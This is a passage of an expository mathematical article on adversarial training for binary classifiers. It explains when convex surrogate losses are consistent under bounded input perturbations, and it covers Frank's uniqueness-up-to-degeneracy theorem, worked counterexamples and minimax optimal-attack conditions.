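# When convex losses are consistent under adversarial perturbation: uniqueness of the adversarial Bayes classifier

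## What is asked of a loss function when inputs can be perturbed?

A binary classifier sorts inputs, such as images, into two classes. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make the classifier get it wrong. Adversarial training, a standard defence, fits the classifier to data perturbed in the worst way within some small distance. Ideally it would minimise the share of perturbed examples that the classifier gets wrong. But this error rate changes in jumps, so it has no useful slope for an optimiser, and training instead minimises a smoother penalty called a surrogate loss. Most common surrogates are convex.

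Replacing the error rate with a surrogate loss is sound if minimizing the surrogate also minimizes the error rate, a property statisticians call consistency. The usual convex losses are consistent for every data distribution when there is no adversary, but no convex loss is consistent for every distribution when an adversary can perturb the inputs. It may still be consistent for many of them. The mathematician Natalie Frank found that, for data with a density, the usual convex losses are consistent under attack exactly when the best classifier under attack is unique, in a somewhat looser sense than the everyday one.

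### Classification without an adversary

Inputs are points x in d-dimensional space, and each carries a label, −1 or +1. Two measures describe the data. P₀(S) is the probability that an example has label −1 and lies in the region S, and P₁(S) is the same for label +1. Their sum P = P₀ + P₁ gives the distribution of inputs regardless of label. A classifier is a set A, the points that it labels +1, and its classification risk is its error rate:

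R(A) = P₁(Aᶜ) + P₀(A),

where Aᶜ is everything outside A.

The probability of label +1 at the point x is denoted η(x). Predicting +1 is wrong with probability 1 − η(x), and predicting −1 is wrong with probability η(x), so the best policy is to choose the likelier label at each point separately. Labelling the set where η(x) > 1/2 as +1 does this, so that set is a Bayes classifier, meaning a minimiser of the classification risk. Either label is optimal where η(x) = 1/2, so Frank (2024), in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, calls the Bayes classifier unique when such ties have probability zero.

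Learning algorithms do not search over sets. They fit a real-valued function f, the score, and predict +1 where f(x) > 0 and −1 where f(x) ≤ 0. Multiplying the score by the true label gives the margin: positive for a correct prediction, negative for an error. The error rate of f, written R(f), is the risk of the set where f > 0. Minimising it on a sample is NP-hard in general, as Frank and Niles-Weed (2022), in *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification*, recall from earlier work. A surrogate loss φ replaces the step from error to non-error by a continuous, non-increasing function of the margin that tends to zero as the margin grows. The surrogate risk is

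Rφ(f) = ∫ φ(f) dP₁ + ∫ φ(−f) dP₀.

The hinge loss max(1 − α, 0), used in support vector machines, and the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−α)), used in logistic regression, are both convex. *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006) explains that convex losses are attractive because, when the score depends linearly on its parameters, minimising the average loss is a convex optimisation problem, for which good algorithms exist. That guarantee does not hold for neural networks, but people train them with the same losses.

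Consistency means that minimising the surrogate risk also minimises the error rate. Call a sequence of functions f₁, f₂, … minimising for a risk if its risk tends to the lowest possible value. The definition uses sequences because training produces them and because a minimum need not exist among real-valued functions. For example, under the exponential loss e^(−α), with every label equal to +1, only an infinite score brings the risk to zero. A loss φ is *consistent for a distribution* P₀, P₁ if every minimising sequence of the surrogate risk Rφ is also a minimising sequence of the error rate R when the data follow that distribution. It is *consistent* if this holds for all distributions.

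The sequences here range over all measurable functions, including ones that no particular network could represent. This separates the effect of the loss from the effects of a limited model and a finite sample. But consistency over all measurable functions does not guarantee consistency over a smaller family, as *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2021) points out.

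For convex losses the test is very simple. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe proved that a convex φ is consistent if and only if it is differentiable at zero with φ′(0) < 0. To see why, fix a point where label +1 has probability η and consider the expected loss there as a function of the score α, the conditional risk:

Cφ(η, α) = ηφ(α) + (1 − η)φ(−α).

The derivative of Cφ(η, α) with respect to α at α = 0 is (2η − 1)φ′(0). This is non-zero unless η = 1/2, and moving the score from zero towards the likelier label then lowers the expected loss. So C∗φ(η), the lowest value of Cφ(η, α) over all scores α, is less than φ(0) whenever η ≠ 1/2. By convexity, scores on the wrong side of zero have expected loss at least φ(0), so no minimising sequence can stay there.

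A convex loss with a kink at zero can be inconsistent. Bartlett and colleagues give the example of a loss equal to e^(−2α) for α ≤ 0 and e^(−α) for α > 0, which is strictly convex and decreasing. At a point where 40% of labels are +1, the best score under this loss is exactly zero. The expected loss of the scores 1, 1/2, 1/3, … therefore approaches the minimum, even though they all predict +1, the less likely label. Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, showed that both convex and non-convex losses fail to be consistent only when a score of zero minimizes the expected loss at some η ≠ 1/2. Equivalently, φ is consistent if and only if C∗φ(η) < φ(0) for all η ≠ 1/2.

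That criterion leaves out the tie, η = 1/2, and at a tie every convex loss behaves the same way. A score of zero costs φ(0), so C∗φ(1/2) ≤ φ(0). And for any score α, convexity gives

½φ(α) + ½φ(−α) ≥ φ(½α − ½α) = φ(0),

so C∗φ(1/2) = φ(0). Where the two labels are equally likely, in other words, a convex loss never rewards a commitment to either of them. Zero is always among the best scores, and for a strictly convex loss it is the only one. Without an adversary this does no harm, because at a tie either prediction is wrong half the time. Scores may hover around zero and flip sign from point to point, and the error rate stays where it was.

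### Adding the adversary

Now suppose that an adversary sees the classifier and the true label, and may move each input by at most ε in some fixed norm before the classifier labels it. The number ε is the perturbation radius. A classifier gets an example right only if it gives the correct label on the whole ε-ball around the input. For a function g, let Sε(g)(x) be the supremum of g over that ball. The adversarial classification risk is

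Rᵋ(f) = ∫ Sε(1{f ≤ 0}) dP₁ + ∫ Sε(1{f > 0}) dP₀,

where 1{·} equals 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. For a set A, write Aᵋ for the points within ε of A; the same risk is then P₁((Aᶜ)ᵋ) + P₀(Aᵋ).

The two enlarged sets overlap. If A is the positive half of the real line, an example labelled +1 counts as an error when x ≤ ε, and one labelled −1 when x > −ε, so every example between −ε and ε is an error whatever its label. Each stretch of decision boundary therefore adds to the error by an amount that depends on how much data lies near it.

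For this reason the recipe of choosing the likelier label at each point no longer works. The loss at x depends on what the classifier does throughout the ball around x, and the balls of neighbouring points overlap, so one has to optimise the whole set at once. Even the existence of a best set takes some proving. Awasthi and colleagues were among several groups to prove it in 2021, and their extended version corrects two errors in the original theorem statements and covers every norm. A minimiser of Rᵋ is called an adversarial Bayes classifier. (Enlarging a Borel set by ε can produce a set that is not Borel, so these papers define the integrals on a larger class of sets, the universally measurable ones. Nothing below turns on this.)

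Adversarial training works with the surrogate version of the same quantity, the adversarial surrogate risk:

Rφᵋ(f) = ∫ Sε(φ(f)) dP₁ + ∫ Sε(φ(−f)) dP₀.

Each example now contributes the worst loss the adversary can cause by moving it within the ball. In practice, the algorithm searches for a perturbation of each training example that raises the current model's loss, then adjusts the model to lower the loss on the perturbed example.

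The definitions of consistency carry over to the adversarial setting. A loss φ is *adversarially consistent for a distribution*, at a given ε, if every minimising sequence of Rφᵋ is also a minimising sequence of Rᵋ for that distribution. It is *adversarially consistent* if this holds for every distribution. A loss can fail to be adversarially consistent because of one peculiar distribution and still be consistent for every distribution likely to arise in practice.

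Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification*, proved that no convex loss has the second property. If zero is an optimal score when the two classes are equally likely, a sequence of functions can shrink towards zero across an ε-ball while taking both signs inside it. The surrogate risk then tends to its optimum, but the adversary can always find a point with the wrong sign. Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, showed that the optimality of zero in this case is the only obstacle. A loss is adversarially consistent for every distribution if and only if C∗φ(1/2) < φ(0). Some non-convex losses satisfy this condition, including the ρ-margin loss and the shifted sigmoid.

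The label given to a score of exactly zero matters. Some earlier papers counted a zero score as an error for both labels. Meunier and colleagues object to this convention with an example that has no adversary, in which all the data lie at one point and both labels are equally likely. The zero function minimises any convex loss there, but under that convention its error is 1, while the best possible error is 1/2. Every convex loss would then be inconsistent even in ordinary classification, which contradicts the classical theory. Giving zero a definite label, here −1, removes this problem, but the inconsistency under adversarial perturbation remains.

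### The standard counterexample

In the simplest failure, both classes are uniform on the closed ball of radius ε around the origin, each with total probability 1/2, so η = 1/2 at every point of the ball. The loss can be any convex loss, or more generally any φ with C∗φ(1/2) = φ(0).

The minimum of Rᵋ is 1/2, and the minimum of Rφᵋ is φ(0). Without an attack every classifier here has error 1/2, and an attack can only raise the error, so Rᵋ is at least 1/2. A classifier that gives the same label everywhere achieves this, because perturbing an input doesn't change its predicted label. Similarly, Rφᵋ is at least C∗φ(1/2) = φ(0), and the function that is zero everywhere achieves it.

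Now let fₙ equal 1/n everywhere except at the origin, where it equals −1/n. Every input lies within ε of the origin. The adversary can therefore move any example labelled +1 to the origin, where its margin is −1/n and the classifier gets it wrong. An example labelled −1 has margin −1/n wherever it stands, unless it stands at the origin itself, and then a nudge in any direction is enough. So the worst loss is φ(−1/n) for every example of either class, and

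Rφᵋ(fₙ) = φ(−1/n) → φ(0), while Rᵋ(fₙ) = 1 for every n.

The surrogate risk approaches its optimum, but the classifier gets every example wrong, even though an error rate of one half was achievable. With the hinge loss and n = 100, the surrogate risk is 1.01 and its optimum is 1, so someone watching only the training loss would think training was nearly finished.

The functions fₙ differ from a constant at a single point, which has probability zero, and their ordinary error rate is 1/2, as good as any. That point matters only because the adversary can move inputs to it. The continuous functions (‖x‖ − ε/2)/(nε) do just as badly, so the jump at the origin is not the cause. These functions are negative near the origin and positive further out, every input in the ball can reach both regions, and all the scores within reach shrink to zero as n grows.

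The zero function, which both sequences approach, minimises both the surrogate risk and the adversarial error, so checking only the exact minimisers of the surrogate would not reveal that the loss is inconsistent here. That check is enough in ordinary classification, where Frank and Niles-Weed show that a loss is consistent if every minimiser of the surrogate risk, infinite scores allowed, also minimises the error rate. They note that this criterion fails under attack, and this example shows why. Functions that converge to zero everywhere can take either sign along the way, and the adversary exploits those signs.

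### How typical is the failure?

Meunier and colleagues warned, based on their result, that adversarial training minimises losses that are not consistent and so could end up far from the best achievable robustness. Whether it does must depend on the data. In the counterexample, every input is equally likely to belong to either class, and the whole distribution fits inside one ball of the adversary's radius. Frank calls it "fairly atypical", which seems fair. Meunier and colleagues also proved that any loss consistent without an adversary is adversarially consistent when some classifier has zero error under attack, as happens when the two classes lie more than 2ε apart. Real problems mostly fall between total overlap and clean separation, and neither result covers those cases.

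Frank (2025), in *Adversarial consistency and the uniqueness of the adversarial bayes classifier*, a paper first posted in April 2024, settles the cases in between for data with a density. The theorem has two hypotheses:

- P is absolutely continuous, meaning that sets of zero volume have zero probability.
- φ is a consistent loss in the ordinary sense, with C∗φ(1/2) = φ(0).

Then φ is adversarially consistent for the distribution P₀, P₁ if and only if the adversarial Bayes classifier is *unique up to degeneracy*. This means that for any two adversarial Bayes classifiers, every measurable set between their intersection and their union is also an adversarial Bayes classifier.

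Every convex loss that passes the derivative test meets the second hypothesis. So do some non-convex losses, such as the unshifted sigmoid 1/(1 + e^α), whose values at α and −α add up to 1. The condition on the right-hand side depends only on the data and ε, not on φ. For a given distribution and radius, the hinge, logistic and exponential losses are therefore either all consistent or all inconsistent.

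The uniform distribution on the ball has a density, so the theorem applies, and the condition fails, as it should. Labelling every point +1 is optimal, and so is labelling every point −1. As sets, these classifiers are the whole space and the empty set, so every other set lies between them. One such set is the whole space without the origin, which is where each fₙ predicts +1. Its error under attack is 1.

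## When do two optimal robust classifiers count as the same?

Without an adversary, two classifiers count as the same if they disagree only on a set of inputs with probability zero. This makes sense because relabelling such a set cannot change the error rate.

Under attack, changing a classifier's prediction at a single point can change its error. In the standard counterexample, both classes are uniform on the same ball, and predicting +1 everywhere has an error of 1/2. Changing the prediction to -1 only at the origin raises the error to 1, because the adversary can move every +1 example there.

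Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021) ran into this problem in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* when proving that a best robust classifier exists. They show that avoiding it by forbidding the adversary from exploiting sets of probability zero can remove most of the attack. For example, if half the data is at −1 with label −1, the other half is at 1 with label +1, and ε is between 1 and 2, then both examples can reach 0, so an unrestricted adversary can always cause at least one of them to be misclassified. An adversary confined to points where there is data cannot move either example to the other's position, which is 2 away, so a classifier that splits the line at 0 makes no errors.

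### Labels that make no difference

Frank calls two adversarial Bayes classifiers A₁ and A₂ *equivalent up to degeneracy* if every measurable set that contains A₁ ∩ A₂ and lies inside A₁ ∪ A₂ is also an adversarial Bayes classifier. Such a set keeps every label on which A₁ and A₂ agree, so equivalence means that the points where they disagree can be labelled in any measurable way and the classifier will still be optimal.

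A set D is *degenerate* for an adversarial Bayes classifier A if every measurable set E with A∖D ⊂ E ⊂ A ∪ D is also an adversarial Bayes classifier. Relabeling the points of D in any measurable way then does not raise the adversarial risk. So two adversarial Bayes classifiers A₁ and A₂ are equivalent up to degeneracy exactly when the set of points on which they disagree is degenerate for either of them. Uniqueness up to degeneracy, the condition in Frank's theorem, means that all adversarial Bayes classifiers are equivalent in this sense.

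The definition requires every labelling of the region where the two classifiers disagree to be optimal, however irregular the labelling. The two constant classifiers in the standard counterexample are not equivalent, even though labelling the whole region +1 is optimal and so is labelling it all −1.

Two particular mixtures are always safe. If A₁ and A₂ are adversarial Bayes classifiers, then so are A₁ ∪ A₂ and A₁ ∩ A₂. To see why, fix an input x and count how many of the sets A₁ and A₂ meet the ε-ball around it. A ball that meets the intersection meets both sets, and a ball that meets the union meets at least one. The count for the union and the intersection together is therefore never higher than the count for A₁ and A₂. Averaging this over class −1, and doing the same with the complements over class +1, gives

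Rᵋ(A₁ ∩ A₂) + Rᵋ(A₁ ∪ A₂) ≤ Rᵋ(A₁) + Rᵋ(A₂).

The right-hand side is twice the minimum risk. Neither term on the left can be below the minimum, so both are equal to it.

With this lemma, we only need to check uniqueness for nested pairs. It is enough to show that whenever one adversarial Bayes classifier contains another, every measurable set between them is also an adversarial Bayes classifier. Bungert and colleagues used the same property, for an adversary that moves inputs by strictly less than ε, to prove that there is a smallest and a largest optimal classifier, in a suitable sense.

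They also give an example with infinitely many optimal classifiers. Four equal point masses sit at the corners (±ε, ±ε) of a square, and diagonally opposite corners have the same label. With their slightly weaker adversary and Euclidean distance, a classifier has zero error under attack if it contains the open ε-balls around the two +1 corners and avoids those around the two −1 corners. Points elsewhere can have either label. They concluded that "one cannot hope for any type of uniqueness". But any set between two of these classifiers also contains the +1 balls and avoids the −1 balls, so it has zero error too, and the classifier is unique in Frank's sense. The same reasoning applies whenever some classifier has zero error under attack. Meunier and colleagues had already proved that the usual losses are consistent in that case.

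### An interval that can take either label

Degenerate regions can also contain data. Frank gives an example on [−1, 1] in which class −1 has density p₀ = 1/5 for |x| ≤ 1/4 and class +1 has density p₁ = 3/5 for 1/4 < |x| ≤ 1. A tenth of the examples have label −1. The classes don't overlap, so without an adversary, a classifier that predicts −1 for |x| ≤ 1/4 and +1 elsewhere makes no errors.

Predicting +1 everywhere gets every −1 example wrong and every +1 example right, for an error of 1/10. The adversary cannot add to this, since the prediction never changes. To do better, a classifier has to predict −1 somewhere in the middle. It can do so without endangering any +1 examples if it stays at least ε away from them, that is, inside the central interval

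J = [−1/4 + ε, 1/4 − ε].

Suppose the classifier predicts −1 on all of J and +1 elsewhere. When ε is below 1/8, the −1 examples with |x| < 1/4 − 2ε are too deep inside J for the adversary to move them out. The adversary can move the other −1 examples, which occupy a total length of 4ε, out of J, where they are misclassified. The error is 4ε/5, which is less than 1/10, so predicting −1 on J is worthwhile.

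At ε = 1/8 the protected core has shrunk to a point. For ε between 1/8 and 1/4, the adversary can move essentially every −1 example out of J, but it still can't move any +1 example into J. However the classifier labels J, it therefore gets all the −1 examples wrong and all the +1 examples right, for an error of 1/10. It can predict −1 on all of J, on half of it, or only at its rational points.

J is therefore a degenerate set. Frank also shows that, for these values of ε, every adversarial Bayes classifier is equivalent up to degeneracy to the one that predicts +1 everywhere. The classifier is unique up to degeneracy even though infinitely many sets are optimal, some of them very irregular.

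J is harmless because it is too narrow for any point in it to be safe from perturbation. More generally, Awasthi and colleagues proved that the adversarial risk cannot rise if we relabel as −1 all the points of a classifier A that lie in no closed ε-ball contained in A. The corresponding statement holds for the points outside A. Conversely, Frank shows that in one dimension, for data with a density, a degenerate interval where there is data cannot be longer than 2ε.

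The members of the class have the same error under attack, but their ordinary accuracy differs. If a classifier predicts −1 on a subset of J of total length s, and +1 elsewhere, then its ordinary error is 1/10 − s/5. The best choice is all of J, which has length 1/2 − 2ε and gives an ordinary error of 2ε/5. The gap between the best and worst members is

1/10 − 2ε/5 = (1 − 4ε)/10.

At ε = 1/8 the gap is 1/20, so a good choice of labels halves the ordinary error from 10% to 5%. At ε = 1/4, where J is a single point, the gap is zero. Frank's paper gives the gap as 2(1 − 4ε)/5, or about 1/5 near ε = 1/8. This looks like a slip, since it is four times too large, and a gap of 1/5 is impossible when even the worst member gets only a tenth of the examples wrong. Frank's conclusion still holds that choosing carefully among equally robust classifiers can reduce the ordinary accuracy lost to robustness,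 but the benefit is smaller.

A formula from Bungert and colleagues explains the gap. They write the adversarial risk as the ordinary risk plus a penalty for the decision boundary. The penalty is the share of examples that the classifier gets right when they are unperturbed but wrong after an attack. Predicting +1 everywhere has an ordinary error of 1/10 and no penalty. Predicting −1 on J reduces the ordinary error by (1 − 4ε)/10, but the newly correct examples all lie within ε of the boundary, so the penalty rises by the same amount.

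### Why the data should have a density

Equivalent classifiers can be grouped into classes only if the relation is transitive, meaning that if A₁ is equivalent to A₂, and A₂ to A₃, then A₁ is equivalent to A₃. The definition does not guarantee this. Frank gives a counterexample with two point masses, where half the data lies at −ε with label −1 and half at ε with label +1. The adversary can move either point to 0, so whichever label 0 has, at least one of them is misclassified. The lowest possible error is therefore 1/2, which the classifiers (0, ∞), [0, ∞) and the whole line ℝ all achieve.

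| Points labelled +1 | Example at −ε under attack | Example at ε under attack | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, ∞) | right | wrong | 1/2 |
| [0, ∞) | wrong | right | 1/2 |
| ℝ | wrong | right | 1/2 |
| (0, ∞) together with −ε | wrong | wrong | 1 |

The first two classifiers differ only at 0, so no other set lies between them and they are equivalent up to degeneracy. The second and third are also equivalent, because both get the example at −ε wrong, and labeling additional negative points +1 cannot cause an error on the example at ε. But (0, ∞) and ℝ are not equivalent, because the set in the last row lies between them and gets both examples wrong.

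This failure of transitivity depends on the examples being exactly 2ε apart. If they were closer, the adversary could move either one to any point in a shared interval. A classifier that protects the first example from attack and one that protects the second would disagree throughout that interval, and a classifier that split the interval between the two labels would leave both examples open to attack. The first two classifiers would therefore not be equivalent.

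Frank proved that equivalence up to degeneracy is transitive, and therefore an equivalence relation, when P is absolutely continuous. Frank's proof uses an optimal attack on the data, but transitivity also follows from another characterization in the same paper. Aᵋ is the set of points from which the adversary can reach A, so the adversary can make the classifier misclassify exactly the −1 examples that lie in Aᵋ. When P is absolutely continuous and ε > 0, A₁ and A₂ are equivalent up to degeneracy if and only if A₁ᵋ and A₂ᵋ agree except on a set of P₀-probability zero. The usual convention of ignoring sets of probability zero therefore works if it is applied to these enlarged sets. Two classifiers are then equivalent when the adversary can make them misclassify the same −1 examples, up to probability zero, and this relation is transitive.

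One direction holds without assuming a density. Suppose that A₁ and A₂ lose the same −1 examples. An input can reach A₁ ∪ A₂ only if it can reach A₁ or A₂, so the union loses exactly those examples. On class +1, the union does no worse than A₁ because it labels fewer points −1, and no better because A₁ is optimal. So A₁ and the union lose the same +1 examples, and by the same argument so do A₂ and the union. Exchanging the roles of the labels shows that the intersection has the same losses too. Any set between the intersection and the union therefore also has these losses and is optimal.

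For the other direction, suppose that A₁ and A₂ are equivalent up to degeneracy and let D be the region where they disagree. A trick from Frank's proof is to label the points of D that have rational coordinates +1 and all the others −1. Both kinds of point are dense, so from anywhere within reach of the interior of D the adversary can now reach both labels. Leaving aside the boundary of D, this classifier loses as many −1 examples as A₁ ∪ A₂ does, and as many +1 examples as A₁ ∩ A₂ does. Equivalence means that it is nevertheless optimal. Since A₁ ∩ A₂ is optimal as well,

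P₀((A₁ ∪ A₂)ᵋ) + P₁(((A₁ ∩ A₂)ᶜ)ᵋ) = P₀((A₁ ∩ A₂)ᵋ) + P₁(((A₁ ∩ A₂)ᶜ)ᵋ).

The second terms cancel, so the union and the intersection lose the same −1 examples. A₁ and A₂ lie between them and therefore lose those same examples too.

Frank shows that when the data distribution has a density, one can freely relabel the boundary points of an adversarial Bayes classifier, because the edge of an ε-enlarged set has zero volume. This is false for the two point masses, since 0 is a boundary point of [0, ∞) and its label determines which half of the data the adversary can cause to be misclassified. For distributions without a density, Frank suggests defining two classifiers as equivalent when their enlarged sets agree. Under that definition, (0, ∞) and [0, ∞) are no longer equivalent.

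### Comparing the errors class by class

The second description leads to a practical test, also due to Frank. For data with a density and ε > 0, the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy if and only if every adversarial Bayes classifier A has the same P₀(Aᵋ), the adversarial error on class −1. Comparing P₁((Aᶜ)ᵋ), the adversarial error on class +1, is equivalent because the two errors add up to the minimum risk.

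Comparing two numbers is enough, even though different sets of examples can have the same total probability, because of the union and intersection lemma. By the lemma, A₁ ∩ A₂ and A₁ ∪ A₂ are also adversarial Bayes classifiers. If every adversarial Bayes classifier has the same error on class −1, these two therefore have equal errors. Under perturbation, the union misclassifies every example from this class that the intersection does, so their errors can be equal only if they misclassify the same examples, up to probability zero. A₁ and A₂ each contain the intersection and are contained in the union, so they must misclassify those same examples too.

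In the standard counterexample the test fails at once. Predicting +1 everywhere gives an error of 1/2 on class −1, and predicting −1 everywhere gives an error of 0, although both classifiers are optimal. (The errors here are shares of all the data, so they add up to the total.)

The test also gives a short proof of uniqueness in the central-interval example for ε between 1/8 and 1/4. Take any classifier, and let T be the set of points in the middle where it classifies −1 examples correctly under attack. Suppose T has total length t > 0. Then the classifier's error on class −1 is t/5 lower than if it predicted +1 everywhere. But it must predict −1 at every point within ε of T, so under attack it misclassifies every +1 example within 2ε of T. The region within 2ε of T has total length at least t + 4ε. At most 1/2 of this length fits in the middle, and 4ε is at least 1/2, so a length of at least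 t lies outside, where the density of +1 examples is 3/5. The error on class +1 rises by at least 3t/5, which is more than the t/5 reduction on class −1, so the classifier cannot be optimal. Every adversarial Bayes classifier therefore has t = 0 and an error of exactly 1/10 on class −1.

Two optimal classifiers with different class errors are enough to disprove uniqueness, but proving uniqueness by comparing class errors requires an argument about all optimal classifiers. Frank gives a third equivalent condition, stated in terms of an optimal attack on the data, which avoids that argument.

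The requirement that ε be positive also matters. At ε = 0, equality of the class errors is equivalent to ordinary uniqueness of the Bayes classifier, which holds exactly when ties (points where η = 1/2) have probability zero. But uniqueness up to degeneracy always holds at ε = 0. Apart from a set of probability zero, two Bayes classifiers can disagree only at ties, and without an adversary the label at one point doesn't affect the error at any other. Every set between two Bayes classifiers is therefore also a Bayes classifier.

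When inputs are uniform on [−1, 1] and a fair coin decides each label, every classifier has an error of 1/2 at ε = 0. The Bayes classifier is then unique up to degeneracy but far from unique in the ordinary sense. For 0 < ε < 1, the two constant classifiers still have an error of 1/2. A classifier that changes its prediction at 0 misclassifies every example within ε of 0 under attack, and half of the others, for an error of (1 + ε)/2. This classifier lies between the two constant ones but is not optimal, so uniqueness up to degeneracy fails for every such ε.

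Consistency changes in the same way. The usual convex losses are consistent for the coin-flip data without an adversary, but by Frank's theorem they are not consistent at any of these positive values of ε. At ε = 0 the optimal classifier is not unique in the ordinary sense, yet the losses are consistent, so testing for ordinary uniqueness would give the wrong answer there.

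## How does the strongest attack show whether the classifier is unique?

Frank's third condition for uniqueness concerns the adversary: one well-chosen attack on the data can constrain all the optimal classifiers at once.

So far the adversary has acted last. It sees the classifier, then moves each example to a point where the classifier errs. We now reverse the order, so the adversary first moves each example by at most ε, and we then choose a classifier knowing how the examples moved. This is an ordinary classification problem on the moved data, and the best classifier predicts the more likely label at each point.

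### Attacks that come before the classifier

An attack of this kind turns the class distributions P₀ and P₁ into new ones, P₀′ and P₁′. To express the limit on the adversary's moves, take two distributions Q and Q′ with the same total mass. A coupling γ of Q and Q′ is a plan for moving one onto the other. Formally, it is a distribution over pairs (x, x′) in which the starting points x follow Q and the end points x′ follow Q′. The ∞-Wasserstein distance is the longest move in the best plan, ignoring moves of probability zero:

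W∞(Q, Q′) = inf { ess sup ‖x − x′‖ : γ a coupling of Q and Q′ }.

The better-known Wasserstein distances average over the moves. For example, carrying the uniform distribution on [0, 1] to the point 0 takes an average move of 1/2, but the longest move is 1, so W∞ = 1. The longest move matters here because the adversary's limit applies to each example. A best plan always exists, so W∞(Q, Q′) ≤ ε means one can turn Q into Q′ without moving anything further than ε.

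Once the adversary has committed to P₀′ and P₁′, the lowest error we can achieve is

R̄(P₀′, P₁′) = ∫ min(η′, 1 − η′) dP′,

where P′ = P₀′ + P₁′ and η′(x) is the probability of label +1 at x in the moved data.

Committing early cannot help the adversary. An example that ends up in a set E must have started within ε of E, so P₀′(E) ≤ P₀(Eᵋ), and likewise for class +1. For every classifier A and every attack within the limit, therefore,

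Rᵋ(A) = P₁((Aᶜ)ᵋ) + P₀(Aᵋ) ≥ P₁′(Aᶜ) + P₀′(A) ≥ R̄(P₀′, P₁′).

Every attack thus gives a lower bound on the adversarial risk of every classifier. If the two ends of this chain are equal for some classifier and attack, both must be optimal. Take the two point masses from the previous section, at −ε and ε. The adversary can move both to 0, where any label is wrong half the time. The classifier (0, ∞) has an adversarial risk of 1/2, so both it and this attack are optimal.

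Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, proved that such a pair always exists:

min Rᵋ(A) = max R̄(P₀′, P₁′),

where the minimum is over all classifiers and the maximum is over all attacks with W∞(P₀, P₀′) ≤ ε and W∞(P₁, P₁′) ≤ ε. This is a minimax theorem. In the language of games, the adversary gains nothing by moving last, and the optimal pair is an equilibrium in which neither side needs to randomise. The proof rests on the inequality behind the union and intersection lemma, a property on which Huber and Strassen had built a theory of robust statistical tests in 1973. Frank and Niles-Weed later removed an assumption that the data have a density.

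When the two classes are equally common, the theorem can be understood through pairs of examples, one from each class, that the adversary can move to the same point. Any classifier gets at most one example of such a pair right under attack. If distance is measured by a norm, two examples form such a pair exactly when they are at most 2ε apart, since both can then reach their midpoint. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) show in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* that if as much of the data as possible is paired up and a share D remains unpaired, the lowest error under attack is (1 − D)/2. Pydi and Jog (2019) gave a simpler proof of this formula in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*.

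### What optimality requires of the attacker and the classifier

Let A be an adversarial Bayes classifier and let P₀*, P₁* be an optimal attack. Let P* be their sum and η* the probability of label +1 in the attacked data. By the minimax theorem, the two ends of the chain of inequalities are equal, so every step is an equality. This gives two conditions, known in optimisation theory as complementary slackness.

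The attacker's condition is that

P₁((Aᶜ)ᵋ) = P₁*(Aᶜ) and P₀(Aᵋ) = P₀*(A).

The left side represents the examples that an adversary who sees A could make it misclassify. The right side represents the examples that A misclassifies after the fixed attack. The fixed attack therefore causes as many errors as any attack on A could, even though the adversary chose it without seeing A.

The classifier's condition is that A is an ordinary Bayes classifier for the attacked data. This means that at P*-almost every point, A predicts the more likely label, which is +1 where η* > 1/2 and −1 where η* < 1/2. Where η* = 1/2, A may predict either label.

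Frank shows that the converse holds too: a classifier and a permitted attack that satisfy both conditions are both optimal.

The standard counterexample shows why the classifier's condition is not enough. In this example, leaving every point in place is an optimal attack because the error is already 1/2. Every set is then a Bayes classifier for the attacked data, including the whole space without the origin. But that set violates the attacker's condition, because every +1 example could be moved to the origin and misclassified, and the attack that moves nothing puts none of them there.

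Both conditions hold for every combination of an optimal classifier and an optimal attack. Any optimal attack is therefore a worst possible attack on every optimal classifier. Frank and Niles-Weed proved a similar result for surrogate losses and suggested that it might explain transfer attacks, in which an adversarial example made for one neural network also fools another. This remains a suggestion because trained networks need not be close to optimal.

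The conditions also give a simpler description of equivalence up to degeneracy. For data with a density and ε > 0, Frank proved that two adversarial Bayes classifiers A₁ and A₂ are equivalent if and only if P* gives probability zero to the set where they disagree. So sets of probability zero don't matter under attack, provided that one measures probability after an optimal attack. The proof uses the fact that A₁ ∪ A₂ and A₁ ∩ A₂ are also optimal. By the attacker's condition, the errors of this union and intersection on class −1 differ by the P₀* probability of the set where A₁ and A₂ disagree. A₁ and A₂ are equivalent exactly when this difference is zero. The same argument works for class +1.

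### Extending η* to every point

Without an adversary, the sets where η > 1/2 and where η ≥ 1/2 are both Bayes classifiers. Thresholding η* in the same way can fail, because the attacked data determine η* only up to sets of P*-probability zero. In the standard counterexample, η* equals 1/2 on the ball, but we could set it to 0 at the origin without changing the attacked distribution. The set where η* ≥ 1/2 would then omit the origin, and the resulting classifier would misclassify every example under attack.

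We therefore need a version of η* with sensible values everywhere, including places that no attacked example reaches. Frank and Niles-Weed showed that there is always an optimal attack with a companion function η̂, defined on the whole space with values between 0 and 1, such that:

- η̂ = η* at P*-almost every point.
- Almost every +1 example moves to a point where η̂ is lowest in the ε-ball around its starting position, and almost every −1 example moves to a point where η̂ is highest in its ball.

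(The October 2024 version of Frank's consistency paper states the rule for the moves with the labels exchanged, but its proofs use the rule as given here.)

The adversary moves each example to the point within reach where the example's own label looks least likely. In the standard counterexample, the constant function η̂ = 1/2 satisfies both requirements.

The set A = {η̂ > 1/2} is an adversarial Bayes classifier because it meets both the attacker's condition and the classifier's condition. For the attacker's condition, take a +1 example that the attack moves from x to x′. The adversary can make A misclassify it exactly when the ball around x contains a point with η̂ ≤ 1/2. Since η̂ is lowest in that ball at x′, this happens exactly when η̂(x′) ≤ 1/2, that is, when A misclassifies the example at x′. The same reasoning works for a −1 example, with the highest value in place of the lowest.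 The classifier's condition holds because A predicts the likelier label wherever the attacked data lie. A nearly identical argument shows that {η̂ ≥ 1/2} is also an adversarial Bayes classifier.

These two classifiers are extremes. By the classifier's condition, every adversarial Bayes classifier A contains almost all the attacked data with η* > 1/2 and almost none with η* < 1/2. The attacker's condition converts this into a statement about the original data:

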